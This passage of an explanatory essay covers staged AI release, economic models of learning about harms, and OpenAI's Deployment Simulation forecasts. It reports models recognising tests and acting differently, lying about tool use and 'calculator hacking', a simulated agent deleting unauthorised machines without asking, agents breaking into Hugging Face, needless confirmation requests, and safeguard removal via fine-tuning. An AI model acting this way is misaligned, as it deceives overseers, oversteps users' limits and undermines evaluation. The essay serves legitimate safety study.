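| Full release, withdrawn after one period if bad | 6 | 16.5 |
| 5% stage that reveals the truth, then full release if good | 7.9 | 9.85 |

In the last column, staging is the worst way to release the system. The company gives up 95% of the first period's benefits to avoid an unlikely danger that it could have ended after one period anyway. The difference between 16.5 and 9.85 is the loss from delay. A much shorter first stage would lose less, if it revealed as much.

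If a stage fully reveals whether a system is bad, staging beats a reversible full release only when the chance of a bad system is above one in six (about 17%). Above that threshold, a single period at full scale would also do more harm than good on average. If the company can't undo a full release, staging is better once the chance of a bad system exceeds about 9%.

In practice, a small stage does not always reveal a bad system. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and suppose that the company widens access whenever it sees no problem. With a 20% chance that the system is bad, the second period is worth 8 − 10(1 − *q*), and the whole plan is worth 10*q* − 2.1. If *q* is below 0.21, the company would do better not to release the system at all. Staging beats a full release that the company can withdraw only if *q* is above 0.81.

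Even when *q* is zero, staging is worth −2.1, better than the −4 of an irreversible full release. This is only weak support for staging, because the system loses 2 per period on average, so any delay helps and never releasing it would be best.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the same trade-off for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability *μ*, the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If this happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

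In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate *λ*, so each year without one lowers the estimated probability *μ* that one is coming, according to *dμ/dt* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*). Their illustration starts with a 20% probability and an average wait of 20 years for a disaster, if one is coming. The estimate drops to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

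A sector should switch once its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to go back. That loss is the current rate of disaster (*μλ*) times the probability that the sector can't go back, times the value of what it would then lose. Sectors where misuse would do the least damage switch first, and the others follow, typically at an accelerating pace. In the illustration, where half the sectors that have switched can't go back and the damage is one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years.

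If the new technology improves faster, adoption should be slower, taking almost 60 years in the illustration. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Another is that faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of the total. The result holds only when damage is large compared with output. In sectors where damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to switch sooner.

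The 40-year figure depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies start at equal quality, so waiting sacrifices nothing at first. They also assume that the speed of learning doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they concede that early adoption may teach people something and could justify experiments in a few sectors. Without that addition, their model supports going slowly and starting with the least dangerous uses, but it gives no reason to expect a small first stage to reveal anything.

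### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only through use. His model also has two periods. In the first, a planner sets AI adoption across the economy at a share *x* of its maximum. If AI is harmful, the probability of a warning is also *x*. If there is no warning, the estimated probability that AI is harmful falls from *μ* to *μ*(1 − *x*) / (*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*).

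Small stages do badly under this assumption. In the two-period example, a 5% stage would have a *q* of only 0.05. The plan would be worth −1.6 if the company then released the system to everyone, and −0.1 if it gave up after the first stage. Gans finds that when the planner can undo adoption, the best choice is adoption by everyone or by no one.

Full adoption is worthwhile in this case if the probability of danger, *μ*, is at most (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*), where *b* is the benefit per period, *d* is the damage before subtracting that benefit, and *δ* is the weight on the second period. (The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus sign.) In the example, *b* is 10, *d* is 60 and *δ* is 1, so the limit is 20/70, or about 29%. The planner should therefore release the system to everyone if the probability of danger is 20%. The first period loses 2 on average,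 but its outcome shows the planner whether to continue.

The answer changes if adoption is irreversible, because a warning is less useful to people who can't fully act on it. The table below gives Gans's results for how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption from what a planner who can't learn would choose. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning, and "in the laboratory" means learning takes time but doesn't require real-world use.

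| Where people discover harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| In real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The two models differ largely because they make different assumptions about how *q* depends on the size of a stage. Gans's proportional rule may suit a harm that depends on how much of society has adopted AI, but it understates the chance of finding common faults. If one user in 10,000 would notice and report a fault, at least one of 50,000 users will almost certainly report it, even if those 50,000 are only 5% of all users. Small stages are therefore good for finding frequent, visible faults in a product with many users.

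*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for general readers, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. Gans expects some consequences of AI to be hard to reverse and wants to find them while people can still limit the damage. His argument fits the irreversible column of the table better than the reversible one.

### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. A firm raises the level of a technology over time by developing or deploying more of it. Information about the technology's dangers can come from the higher level or from the passage of time. A regulator wants to restrain the firm but doesn't know what the firm knows or how much risk it is willing to take.

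One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the level the technology may reach by each date. The firm may not exceed the cap and pays nothing for staying at or below it. The cap never falls, and how far it rises by each date depends on what the regulator has learned by then, so it can rise quickly after good news and stay where it is after bad news. To set the cap, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

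Their first theorem is that this cap gives society the strongest worst-case guarantee of any scheme in the model, including taxes. Society does at least as well on average as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself, however the firm learns and whatever its appetite for risk within the assumed range. The cap works because the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society is, so when private bad news makes the firm go slower than the cap allows, society would want it to slow down too.

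The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the plan. A scheme is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another scheme would be clearly better. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent scheme that gives the guarantee in the first theorem.

These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the technology is either good or bad, with benefits or harms that grow with its level, and that nobody can reduce the level once the firm has raised it. They also assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, which may be false if victims complain to the regulator and not to the company. Finally, they assume that the firm's gains rise and fall with society's, though it may capture more of a success or suffer less from a failure. This last assumption excludes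 a company that profits from a system it knows to be harmful. But if such a company went as fast as the cap allowed, society would still get the path the regulator had chosen.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model so that a bad technology can become good as people develop safeguards, though this is less likely at larger scale. Waiting then allows time to build defences as well as to gain information, and an adjusted speed limit keeps both guarantees.

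A company that sets its own gates is doing something similar, but the theorems don't cover it, because they concern a regulator restraining a firm that might otherwise go too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how fast AI should go, who should set the limit, or how to enforce it. They say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The version of their paper that says this is from June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

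### Harms that appear only at scale

Some harms have a *q* close to zero in any small stage. Cover letters, for instance, stop being useful to employers only once most applicants write them with a chatbot. Gans observes that laboratory tests can find the direct effects of a technology but not what happens after people have adjusted to it. His example is a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but changes behaviour more broadly once deployed. A trial on a small share of users has much the same weakness.

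His answer is to release such systems sooner and correct them afterwards, which works only if somebody can still correct them. Acemoglu and Lensman draw the opposite lesson, using schools as an example. They suggest that once language models are in use throughout secondary education, it may be impossible to remove them even if they turn out to harm learning. The disagreement is about whether a release can be reversed, so a deployer should ask who would have to give the system up and whether they could.

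Defenders of staging can partly address this problem by giving the system to everyone in one school or town instead of a few people everywhere. This can reveal effects that depend on classmates and neighbours, but not effects on a national election or labour market.

A release can also be limited by the skill needed to use the model, which the number of users doesn't show. GPT-2 was available to anyone, but only people with some programming skill could do much with it. Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy public interface could later let unskilled people misuse it. Nine months with little sign of misuse of the bare model were therefore weak evidence of what would happen once such an interface existed.

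### Abrupt gains in capability

Iterative deployment relies on each system being similar enough to the last that earlier lessons still apply. thezvi doubts this will continue. He thinks several OpenAI systems, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, may already have been abrupt steps. He is most worried about later steps, when greater capability could stop safeguards from working and, at the same time, make failures more dangerous. If capabilities grow exponentially, a developer who waits for visible harm before acting will act too late.

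Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a milder version of this point to Nolan. He thinks iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would always change so little from one release to the next.

A good record can lead a company to stop staging too soon. Suppose that after ten harmless releases a company lowers its estimate of the chance that the next system is bad from 20% to 5%. By the table above, it should then skip the small stage and release to everyone. But if the eleventh system is a new kind of system and the chance is still 20%, releasing to everyone is worth 6, while staging would have been worth 7.9. If the company also can't withdraw the system, releasing to everyone is worth −4.

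OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It says that if a future model's risks outweigh its benefits, the company may test the model in secure settings, limit access to trusted users, or release tools the model has made instead of the model itself.

A better reply for defenders of staging is that, although abrupt gains undermine lessons drawn from earlier systems, a staged rollout tests the new system directly. If the system is unfamiliar, that is a reason to make the first stage smaller and more cautious.

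This reply fails when a system can do its full damage with few users or none. The example assumed that a 5% stage does 5% of the harm. If a bad system does all of its harm in the first stage, however few people have it, the plan is worth 0.4 − 10 + 8 = −1.6, even though that stage reveals whether the system is bad. The attack on Hugging Face came from a system with no outside users, so limiting their number would not have prevented it.

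thezvi accepts iterative deployment for current systems, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He would also allow a developer to move much faster when it keeps the weights, because it then has better options if something goes wrong.

### Behaviour that changes under observation

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An AI system could do something similar without anyone planning it, if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests. If something distinguishes the first stage from later ones, such as a particular type of user or visible monitoring, the system may behave well in the first stage and badly afterwards. In that case *q* is close to zero, and adding users or time will not raise it.

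People can do this too. A fraudster who finds a useful trick during a small, closely watched stage has good reason to save it until millions of people have the system and nobody is reading individual conversations.

Defenders can fairly reply that an AI system will find it harder to distinguish a live stage from full release than to distinguish a laboratory test from full release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. This is good evidence that early use can find failures that tests don't, but it can't show how much early use misses. Deployers can reduce the problem by keeping monitoring and permissions the same when they widen access, so that a system has fewer clues about which stage it is in.

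### Lessons that arrive after the next model

OpenAI had about three months between versions of GPT-2, which was long enough to survey readers and build a detector, but not to find out whether machine-written news was changing people's political views. A study that follows pupils through a school year may finish after the developer has replaced the model they were using, perhaps more than once.

Releasing a system can also shorten the time available for learning. thezvi argues that ChatGPT's release mainly set off a huge increase in AI use and spending, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. Competitors can also learn from a released model by studying or imitating its outputs. Even if OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT after a month, people would still have known that such a product was possible and popular.

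Some lessons from deploying one model still apply to the next, particularly lessons about people. What a company learns about how spammers work, for example, will probably still be useful when they move to a newer model. Looking back on the two years after it opened its API to outside developers in June 2020, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that it had learned far more from deployment than it could have from research alone. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it can't observe what it would have learned by spending that time on research.

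An adaptive speed limit addresses the timing, because the regulator can keep the cap where it is until it has learned enough to raise it. A company can impose the same rule on itself by holding back its next model until it has the results from the last one. But a rival may release an equivalent model in the meantime, as the group at Brown did with GPT-2.

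## Estimating behaviour before release

The two-period example assumed a 20% chance that the system was bad. A real company has to estimate that chance, mostly from tests, and most pre-release tests give poor estimates of how often a failure will happen.

### What difficult prompts can show

Before release, developers try a model on prompts that people wrote by hand, that another model generated, or that caused trouble in the past. Testers called red-teamers also try to make the model fail, including by getting around its safeguards. If one of them gets it to explain how to make a poison, the developer knows this failure is possible, which may be reason enough to fix it. But the developer still doesn't know whether one user in a thousand or one in a hundred million will get the same answer, because the tester chose the prompt to make the model fail.

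OpenAI tests its models on "Challenging Prompts", real user requests on which earlier models misbehaved. In the system card for GPT-5.4, the safety document published with that model, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates both on these prompts and in real use. GPT-5.4 replied unacceptably to 21% of the Challenging Prompts on harassment and 6.7% of those on sexual content. In real conversations, disallowed sexual content was more common than harassment, appearing in 110 of every 100,000 replies compared with 63. Four successive models passed every Challenging Prompt on extremism, but all four produced some extremist content in real use.

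A good score can also be misleading if the model exploited a loophole in the test. The American standards agency NIST (2025) treats this as a problem of external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the study that produced it.

### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often a new model will misbehave by replaying conversations that people had with an older one. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the old model's reply and everything after it. The candidate model, which OpenAI is considering releasing, then writes a new reply. For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 to check a household budget and then asked a follow-up question about tax, the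 candidate model could be given the conversation through the tax question and answer it.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any important ones to their list and write a grader for each, a set of instructions that another AI model follows to label replies. They then freeze the graders. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast rate for that behaviour. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations and compare the two rates.

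Freezing the graders stops the researchers from adjusting the measurement once they know the answer, but it doesn't correct the graders' errors. If a grader misses half of all harassment, it will probably miss about half both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate even though both numbers are too low.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4 but studied the earlier models only in retrospect. Eleven of the behaviours concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

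The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before it looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second set, so they test forecasts made after release but without knowledge of the outcomes.

The table shows some of them, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
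|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best in the first row. The rate of lying about tools was three times as high in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, and the researchers forecast the new rate to within 5%. Their forecast in the last row, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of about 21. Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers forecast that this problem would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled from the old model to the new one.

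The researchers also tested whether the method could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. Among categories that the difficult prompts also cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports this as 92% against 54%, which makes 13 cases sound like more evidence than they are. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were on extremism, where the score was always perfect and so could not show a change.

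A decision-maker doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so the results for all 27 comparable cases are a fairer guide. Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of them and the difficult prompts in 16, a smaller improvement than in the cases where rates changed a lot.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a model. The observed rates ran from under 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, so even a forecaster who knew only that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare would get a high correlation. The median error, a more useful measure, was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7.

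The simplest alternative to Deployment Simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. When little changes, the old rate is already a good estimate, and a simulation adds errors of its own. But the old rate cannot show that a new model is worse, so a developer should look at both.

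Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with rates estimated from the difficult prompts. The forecasts were closer to the outcomes on 6 of 9 behaviours, an advantage that was barely statistically significant. The researchers say this should not count as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before release were not significantly more accurate than either alternative. OpenAI staff ran all of these checks on conversations that outsiders can't see, so the findings still need independent replication.

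### Why some forecasts were far off

A replay can give a wrong estimate because its conversations differ from those the new model will have, or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. To separate these two sources of error, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This removed the mismatch in conversations, so any difference between the estimated and observed rates had to come largely from the environment.

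Most of the largest errors came from the environment, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, since a web search today may not return what it did in January. If they are right about the cause, later forecasts should have fewer large errors, though the published results don't yet show this.

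The estimate also depends on when the sampled conversations took place. Rates of misbehaviour varied from week to week with the same model, and for a typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Some of this variation may reflect changes that OpenAI made to the model's instructions during that time. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

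Eight of the 11 forecasts of harmful content for GPT-5.4 were too low, and two were too high. Underestimates are worse than overestimates for a release decision, and a developer with a record like this should adjust its next forecasts upwards.

### Conversations that the sample leaves out

The researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history), business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's own employees, and any conversation with an attached file. The main study also excluded the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A person planning a fraud has good reason to use a Temporary Chat or refuse to share data, so the sample may understate misuse. The rates also may not apply to patients at a hospital that uses the model through the API.

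Old conversations also can't contain requests that people will make only once a model can do something new. If a developer adds video input to a text model, the old conversations won't include questions about uploaded videos. Forecasts based on them may therefore be least reliable for the abrupt gains in capability that worry critics of iterative deployment.

The graders label individual replies, so in both the forecast and the check after release, the researchers could miss harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

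Tests before release can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure a behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles ten million messages a day, a failure just below that limit could happen almost 50 times daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. A deployer who sees no failures can conclude more from a larger sample, so sample size also matters when deciding how large to make each stage of a rollout.

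The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release. But this is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rare kind of misbehaviour, because calculator hacking was fairly common and is the only new kind they know of in these ChatGPT conversations.

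### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Ivanov notes in a forum post that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, cited this awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

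Williams and colleagues measured the problem by showing transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The obvious clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model for themselves or wanting help with schoolwork.

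A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. In tests for scheming, or covertly working against the developer's wishes, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned 26.8% of the time that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in simulated ones.

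Models find simulated conversations much harder to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations, which is perhaps the strongest argument for the method. Models were also less suspicious in the simulation than in real use. One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. If so, the lower figure is partly due to the simulation having too few such errors and changes.

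The searches also depend on models writing out their reasoning. A future model that writes out less of its reasoning could recognise a test without leaving any sign, and several of the graders for dishonesty would also stop working.

### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change their environment. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on files or network services that have since changed. Giving the candidate model access to live systems would solve this but could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, as happened to Hugging Face.

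The researchers instead had another language model simulate the tools. When the agent tries to open a file, the simulator writes what the computer would have returned. It can consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex. A third model then compared a real and a simulated transcript of each task and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these extra resources, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when the simulator had all of them.

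This is promising for internal deployment, but a simulated transcript that another AI model classifies as real can still be wrong about what the agent would have done. The researchers had also tuned their simulator against this same kind of judge, and they used only tasks for which they had the complete code.

A simulation can produce useful warnings even when the rates it estimates are uncertain. In one simulation of internal use, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and killed the processes running there. A company could respond to this single case by requiring confirmation before any deletion. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi reads the system card as evidence that the model is too willing to override users' restrictions and has a problem with lying.

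### A version for outsiders

Regulators and academics don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing what they typed. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five recent OpenAI models and compared the results with private data.

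Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from private data, but better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. In the main paper's comparison of three models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 using WildChat, at a rate similar to the real one.

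Forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger on the six behaviours most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools, than on the rest. WildChat's conversations are mostly short, and 3% contain only a greeting. Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

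Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. They aren't sure why, but suggest both methods may mainly measure common faults such as made-up facts. An OpenAI model judged the responses, and it might favour other OpenAI models. A different judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI.

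An outsider using the method before release still needs the developer to provide the model. To check the forecast afterwards, they also need the real rates, which only the developer has. A regulator could ask for both and obtain them without seeing any private conversations.

### Forecasting rare failures

To study the rarest failures, researchers need more than a pass or fail from each test, because a model that refuses a dangerous request once may still comply on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each request in a small sample produces the harmful behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest in a much larger sample.

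The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that among the riskiest requests, the log of the fraction scoring at least *ψ* follows a straight line when plotted against *ψ*. If that fraction is 1/*n*, then log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extend the line.

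For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, with this tenfold increase in requests. If that trend continues, the riskiest request in 100,000 would have an exponent of about −1.8, or a chance of roughly one in 60. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 test requests would still have good reason to worry.

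When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes in their main misuse test, 72% were that close. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such forecasts can still help distinguish a one-in-100 risk from a one-in-a-million risk before release. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

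The weakness is that the small and large samples came from the same language model, which the researchers had told to write dangerous requests. They didn't study what happens when real users ask for different things, or when attackers change their approach after each refusal. To save computing power, they also mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, though a model could give the same instructions in many other words.

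In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) criticise this shortcut and offer a way to avoid it. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took one reply to each. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

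Making 10,000 attempts at every request takes a lot of computing, so researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that misbehaves more often. They collect harmful replies from this version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to produce a reply, that reply counts for one thousandth. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but most customers don't. Harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a developer should test many versions of each request.

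To forecast harm from these probabilities, a developer also needs to know how often people will make the request. If one message in a million asks how to make a certain poison and the model complies one time in 1,000, a service with ten million messages a day would produce the instructions about once every 100 days. But one person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting them. Deployment Simulation estimates how common a failure is in ordinary use, so it is little help in predicting whether such a person will succeed.

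### A forecast for a release decision

According to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI already estimates rates of disallowed content from representative conversations. A useful forecast for a release decision would also include what the developer plans to do about each result. The example below is for an invented chatbot that will send ten million replies a day.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hateful text in a reply, by a grader frozen on 1 March |
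| Sample | 200,000 replies to last month's conversations, without business accounts or attachments |
| Current model's rate | 18 per 100,000 |
| Forecast for the new model | 25 per 100,000 |
| Plausible range, from past errors | 5 to 125 per 100,000 |
| Replies affected each day at full release | 500 to 12,500 |
| Highest acceptable rate, set before the forecast | 50 per 100,000 |
| Decision | Release to a first group only, because the range extends above the limit |
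| Next check | After two weeks, with the same grader |

The range assumes the true rate could be five times higher or lower than the forecast, since most of OpenAI's forecasts fell within a factor of two to five. A range based only on sampling error would be much narrower and would give false confidence. Setting the limit first makes it harder for a company that wants to release the system to decide afterwards that 125 is acceptable.

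Each behaviour needs its own limit, because a combined count would hide failures that could lead to deaths, such as replies that encourage suicide, among nuisances such as invented web searches. When a severe failure is too rare for the simulation to measure, the developer should report red-team results and rare-event estimates separately rather than enter a zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

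A company with no past conversations to replay, such as a hospital buying its first diagnostic tool, may have to rely on a silent trial for its first estimate. A company that has them should publish its forecasts, including those that turned out wrong. If it forecasts 1.7 cases per 100,000 and then observes 35, it should hold the release at its current stage and distrust other forecasts from the same simulation until it knows what went wrong.

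## Choosing who gets access and in what form

A developer can't rely on a forecast of how people will use a chatbot to predict what they will do with the same model if they can download it, or what security specialists will do with a version that refuses less. The developer therefore has to choose the users and the form of access before it can forecast the harm, and it should repeat the forecast if it changes either.

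### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems into six levels of access, based on releases from 2018 to 2022. The table gives an example of each level and shows what the developer can usually see, restrict and reverse.

| Level | Example at first release | See | Restrict | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's Imagen | All use, since only staff have the system | Everything | All access |
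| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 | Depends on the form of each stage | The timing and content of the next stage | Later stages, and earlier ones only if the developer hosts them |
| Hosted | Midjourney | Accounts, prompts and outputs | Users, topics, features and volume | Access for everyone at once |
| Cloud or API | GPT-3 | Requests, but often not the people behind them | The same, plus functions such as fine-tuning | The same, though customers' products may stop working |
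| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Downloads at most | Who may download, with little power to enforce it | Future downloads only |
| Fully open | BLOOM, which also came with its data and code | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Nothing |

Staged release fits awkwardly in this list because it describes the timing of access, and the other levels describe its form. Each stage of GPT-2's release was a model people could download, but a company could also expand access to an API in stages.

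Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as a separate choice from the form of access. A hosted system can be open to everyone or only to approved testers. A developer can gate downloads too, but it can't stop an approved researcher from passing the file to a colleague. Solaiman still thinks gating a download is better than not gating it, because it makes sharing harder.

A leak can cut a stage of a rollout short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. The company mainly lost time, since it was going to publish the weights anyway, but a company that meant to keep its weights private would have permanently lost control of the model.

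### Structured access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) credits researcher Toby Shevlane with introducing structured access, which lets people use a model without having a copy of it. It also lets a developer give different people different versions of one model. For example, the developer could answer a vaccine laboratory's questions about viruses but refuse the same questions from the public, keep a record of the answers, and end the laboratory's access if it breaks the terms. A developer that publishes the weights loses this option because everyone gets the same file.

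Hosting a model gives its developer incomplete control over it. Solaiman reports that outsiders used a testing tool through OpenAI's API to work out the undisclosed sizes of its GPT-3 models. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. A developer that looks for such attacks can detect them and block the customer. Customers can also share passwords or show strangers their screens.

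Structured access also has drawbacks for outsiders. A researcher who wants to criticise a company's model needs the company's permission to study it, and the company can withdraw that permission. Hosted access is worse for research than an API, since it usually allows little more than typing a question and reading the reply.

### Price and ease of use

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues sort the obstacles to using a released model into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability, and utility, which includes whether the model works in the user's language.

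Prices from early 2025 show that the label "open" is a poor guide to a model's reach. Running DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, on local hardware required about $256,000 of specialised chips. Through DeepSeek's API, the same model cost $1.10 per million tokens of output, compared with $30 for OpenAI's closed GPT-4. Most people who used the open model therefore had good reason to use it through a host, which could monitor them. But DeepSeek had also published much smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning model, some of which could run on a personal computer without a host monitoring their use.

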